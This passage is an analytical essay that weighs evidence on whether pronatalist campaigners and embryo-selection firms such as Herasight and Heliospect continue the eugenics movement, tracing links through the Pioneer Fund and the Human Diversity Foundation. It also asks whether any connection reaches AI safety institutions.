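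Dolan told NPR that he wants a solution to low birth rates that works for everyone, and called it a tragedy that liberals are not raising children with their own interests and talents. That regret suggests he does not want only a right-wing aristocracy. But he could want both more births in general and a better-bred elite, and his podcast is good evidence that he wants such an elite.

#### The Collinses

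The evidence against the Collinses is stronger because Malcolm described a difference between what they say in public and what they want. In September 2023, he told HOPE not hate's undercover reporter that they assure journalists their campaign "isn't just for the elites" but do target elites. When the remark became public, he said he had meant his marketing strategy, since ideas spread from elites to everyone else. That would account for the word "target", but not for what he told the reporter next about the same small network of influential people, that "they are also the people we want having kids".

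Emily Merchant calls tech pronatalism a vehicle for eugenics. This conversation supports her view of the Collinses better than anything they have said to the press, but it isn't evidence about other technologists who want more babies. Lillian Tara, who then ran the couple's organisation, Pronatalist.org, went further than Malcolm Collins and three times described her work with them as eugenics. He says she has since left.

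The couple reject the label. Simone let it pass when Edward Dutton introduced her on his podcast as being involved in "basically eugenics", and Malcolm later said there was no point in disputing every accusation. When NPR asked Simone whether their work gives cover to extremists, she called white nationalism "obviously evil" and "dumb", but added that its supporters were "just trying to point out" that genetic groups have different general traits. Her answer denies a wish for white supremacy but doesn't address the charge of eugenics, which someone with no racial preference could still deserve.

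Malcolm also believes that average intelligence is falling for genetic reasons. He cited a study in which the IQ of American university students had dropped by 0.2 points a year, but the study attributed the drop to the much larger share of young people who now go to university. Even so, he does not meet the second part of Gusev's test. He said he would never persuade the general population to fix the problem and did not think there was an ethical way to do so. He called people "the dumb ones" on a podcast, which is contemptuous, but he has not urged them to stop having children.

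### The dispute over Herasight

The argument over the word "eugenics" turned to one company, Herasight, on 13 December 2025, when Gusev published *Embryo selection company Herasight goes all in on eugenics*. He charges that Herasight promotes embryo selection for eugenic reasons. He does not consider embryo selection eugenic in itself, and thinks very few parents choose an embryo to improve the population.

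Gusev relies partly on Anomaly's 2018 paper and partly on a newer Herasight paper about the ethics of screening, with Anomaly as first author. The newer paper's list of benefits begins with those to "future people". Gusev takes this phrase as a euphemism for genetic stock, because the discussion moves from the welfare of individual children to the costs and benefits for society. He also reads the paper as an attempt to stigmatise parents who don't screen. He reports that when someone asked whether the company's goal was eugenics, Anomaly answered, "Yes, and it's great!"

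Gusev overstates some of this. He describes the licensing scheme as sterilisation under a new name, and says that Anomaly mentions sterilisation as an example of the "other costs" for unlicensed parents. In the paper, Anomaly mentions it to explain why American judges find it hard to enforce orders against having more children, and does not propose it as a penalty. Gusev's own test also requires stigma or force that restricts reproduction. Blaming parents for failing to screen puts unpleasant pressure on them to have IVF, but it does not tell them to remain childless. The blame would meet the test if it led people who could not afford screening to conclude that they should not have children.

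Anomaly replied under the post, objecting to Gusev's description of him as a self-proclaimed eugenicist. Gusev added a note that the description was not Anomaly's own. The College Fix reports that Anomaly has criticised accusations that Herasight promotes eugenics. He can't be using his 2018 definition, because it counts any attempt to have children with beneficial traits as eugenic, which would include Herasight's whole business. If he now means coercion, he is using the word in a sense that he and his co-authors called misguided in 2021.

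Other critics made different complaints in 2026. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) accuses companies such as Herasight of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. In *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'*, Ball (2026) applies the label to a service that lets parents pick the embryo they find most genetically acceptable. In *Screening for depression opens the door to eugenics*, O'Malley (2026) would accept a test for Huntington's disease but fears that selecting against depression would deprive the world of unusually sensitive people. Fechtel's worry is about competitive pressure, while Gusev's charge concerns the reasons Herasight gives, including its remarks about the population, so either criticism could hold without the other.

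Gusev was also surprised by how little other geneticists said. Researchers who study the genetics of education had warned in print for a decade that nobody should use their scores to make predictions about individuals. Turkheimer notes that some of those researchers now help run the companies.

### From the Pioneer Fund to the Human Diversity Foundation

The clearest line of descent from the old eugenics movement runs through the Pioneer Fund. Wickliffe Draper, a rich industrialist who sympathised with the Nazis, founded it in 1937, and its first act was to screen a Nazi film about hereditary disease. After the war it paid for research meant to show that black people were less intelligent than white people. *Race Science Inc*, a report by the campaign group HOPE not hate, concludes that the fund has relaunched as the Human Diversity Foundation, a private company in Wyoming.

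A reporter for the group met Matthew Frost, founder of the online magazine Aporia, at a far-right conference in Estonia in May 2023, then spent six months posing as a rich investor. Frost described an organisation with a public side, which included Aporia and Edward Dutton's YouTube channel, and an "underground research" team that tried to place papers about race and intelligence in academic journals. Emil Kirkegaard, a Danish writer on the same subject, had set up the company in November 2022. The Guardian, which shared in the reporting, reported that the American dating-site entrepreneur Andrew Conru had provided more than $1 million, in an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

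The evidence for the relaunch varies in strength:

| What supposedly passed to the foundation | Evidence | Reply or contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's remaining $277,873 | Frost said on film that it "was left to Emil" | The fund's filing of May 2024 did not show a transfer |
| The journal *Mankind Quarterly* | An internal slide listed it, and leaders said "we have" it | No reply reported |
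| Researchers | Bryan Pesta, a former grantee, attended the team's meetings | No reply reported |
| A new source of money | Frost and a colleague named Conru as the investor of $1.3 million | Conru's lawyer confirmed that he had helped to fund the project, said it had strayed from free and non-partisan research, and announced that he had cut ties |

The continuity of people and work is well supported, but the claim that the fund's money was transferred depends on the word of a man who was trying to impress an investor. The Spectator has since attacked the reporter for using a fake passport, which it treats as a criminal matter, while The Guardian said it was satisfied with its editorial process. The passport may matter legally, but it doesn't make the footage false, and Conru's lawyer confirmed the most important payment.

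This line reaches the Natal Conference. Dutton, who was on the conference's programme in 2023, was the only person to receive money from the Pioneer Fund that year. Jared Taylor, a white nationalist whose organisation received at least $212,000 from the fund between 1994 and 2008, came as a guest. Malcolm Collins said he had not known Taylor would be there. Among the other speakers, Diana Fleischman hosts Aporia's podcast part-time, and Jordan Lasker's reported pseudonym, Cremieux Recueil, has appeared in the magazine. These four people's ties to the fund or its successor are a much firmer link to the old movement than a similarity of ideas, though no report shows either organisation paying for the conference.

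The ideas are also similar. The historian Alexandra Stern told NPR that early eugenicists feared "race suicide" because white middle-class women were going to college or pursuing careers instead of having babies, and that President Theodore Roosevelt spread the phrase. Anomaly makes a version of the same complaint, without the racial category, in his remarks about career women and cats. He cites a paper co-written by Richard Lynn, later the Pioneer Fund's president, for his claim about intelligence and birth rates.

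Merchant instead traces the science behind the IQ scores back to eugenics. Many of the psychologists who founded behaviour genetics belonged to the American Eugenics Society and hoped their research would support programmes to raise average intelligence. Today's genetic studies of education build on their field, though Merchant told UC Davis that researchers in the newer field don't seem to know this history. If so, they inherited the eugenicists' methods and questions but not their programme. Similarly, Galton introduced correlation into statistics, but a weather forecaster who uses it isn't continuing his eugenic work. Merchant worries that parents may come to see inequality as genetic and invest in their own children's DNA at the expense of schools and other public goods. That could happen even without the historical link to eugenics, but the link is a reason to watch for it.

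### Heliospect's connections

HOPE not hate's other investigation began over lunch in London in October 2023, when Simone Collins showed the undercover reporter a website that ranked her frozen embryos by predicted IQ. The Collinses then referred him to the company behind it, a Heliospect Genomics affiliate that called its product PolygenX. He posed as a customer, and the company quoted him $50,000. An employee told him that couples could rank up to 100 embryos by "IQ and the other naughty traits that everybody wants", according to *US startup charging couples to ‘screen embryos for IQ’* (Devlin, Burgis and colleagues, 2024).

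Heliospect had built its scores with data from UK Biobank, whose volunteers had agreed to support research on preventing and treating illness. Selecting embryos for IQ is illegal in Britain. UK Biobank said Heliospect's use of the data was entirely consistent with its access conditions.

The investigators reported several ties between the people around the company and the far right:

| Person | Reported tie | Reply |
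|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Anomaly | Called himself a "race realist" on a video call and hosted events for Aporia | Denies holding far-right views, opposes discrimination, and says he began to disagree with Aporia during 2023 |
| Tobias Wolfram, chief science officer | Posted twice in the Telegram group of Martin Sellner, an Austrian far-right activist | Calls himself a libertarian who has joined protests against the far right, and says he did not realise whose group it was |
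| A research consultant | Appeared in hacked customer records of a Nazi music website | Denies any far-right sympathy; the company says it removed him |
| Curtis Dunkel, research consultant | Wrote for *Mankind Quarterly* and Aporia | Says he had a short contract concerning ADHD and has published in many places |

Michael Christensen, the founder, said that watching relatives suffer from hereditary illness had motivated him, and the investigators made no claim about his politics. Some of the other replies are less convincing. Anomaly says he came to disagree with the magazine Aporia before 2024, but he hosted an Aporia event in New York in February 2024. He also said that parents, not the state, should make reproductive decisions, which is hard to reconcile with his discussion of parental licensing.

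Even so, these are ties between individuals. The investigators did not report any payment from the Pioneer Fund or the Human Diversity Foundation to Heliospect. Aporia's ownership was secret until October 2024, so Anomaly may not have known that he was hosting an event for the fund's successor, though he could read what the magazine published. The link between Heliospect's sales presentation and the Pioneer Fund is indirect. One slide cited a paper by a researcher who had received money from an institute that the fund had supported. The paper put the heritability of IQ at 42 per cent, well below the 60 to 80 per cent on the slide.

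Anomaly and Wolfram, two of the three men who met the reporter, went on to Herasight, and O'Malley names Wolfram as its co-founder. This supports the view that Herasight is Heliospect under a new name, but it is also consistent with people leaving one company and starting another. Anomaly's stated wish to reclaim Galton's spirit is better evidence of descent from the old eugenics movement than the Telegram posts or the customer records, because he claimed the connection himself, in print, and later became the company's public voice.

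### Whether any line reaches an AI safety institution

HOPE not hate's reports on the Human Diversity Foundation and Heliospect name no AI safety institution as a funder, partner or employer. The investigators were investigating the far right, so they could have missed a connection to AI research. But Frost was trying to attract an investor and boasted about the foundation's rich readers, saying that Marc Andreessen paid $500 a year for Dutton's newsletter. If an AI safety institute had supported his work, he would have had strong reason to mention it.

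The most direct link between the foundation and MIRI is Peter Thiel, who has donated to MIRI. Kirkegaard says Thiel flew him out for a one-hour meeting in 2019, three years before the foundation existed, and was pleased enough to ask for other people to meet. Thiel did not respond to questions about this. Kirkegaard says that he and his associates never got any money from Thiel, so nothing is known to have passed between the foundation and MIRI.

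Academic co-authorship is another link. In 2020, Walter Veit, who was first author on the 2021 article with Anomaly, published a paper on cognitive enhancement with a group including Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg. Bostrom then ran the Future of Humanity Institute, a borderline case of an AI safety institution. But philosophers who write about enhancement often publish together, and Bostrom's own work on embryo selection is far better evidence of his views than a co-author's later article with someone else.

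Jaan Tallinn's $482,000 grant to Pronatalist.org is a more substantial link because it involved money. Tallinn is a major donor to AI safety, and the couple who received the grant were sending customers to PolygenX a year later. The grant is evidence of a present connection between a funder and selective pronatalism, but it isn't evidence that AI safety descends from eugenics, which would require something to have passed from eugenics to AI safety.

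Only the ancestry that Gebru and Torres trace, from Julian Huxley to MIRI, leads from eugenics to an AI safety institution. An idea about transforming the human species passed down this line. The case for the ancestry does not include a grant, a member or an office that passed from Huxley's British Eugenics Society to the Extropians, whereas Frost claimed that the Pioneer Fund's money had passed to Kirkegaard.
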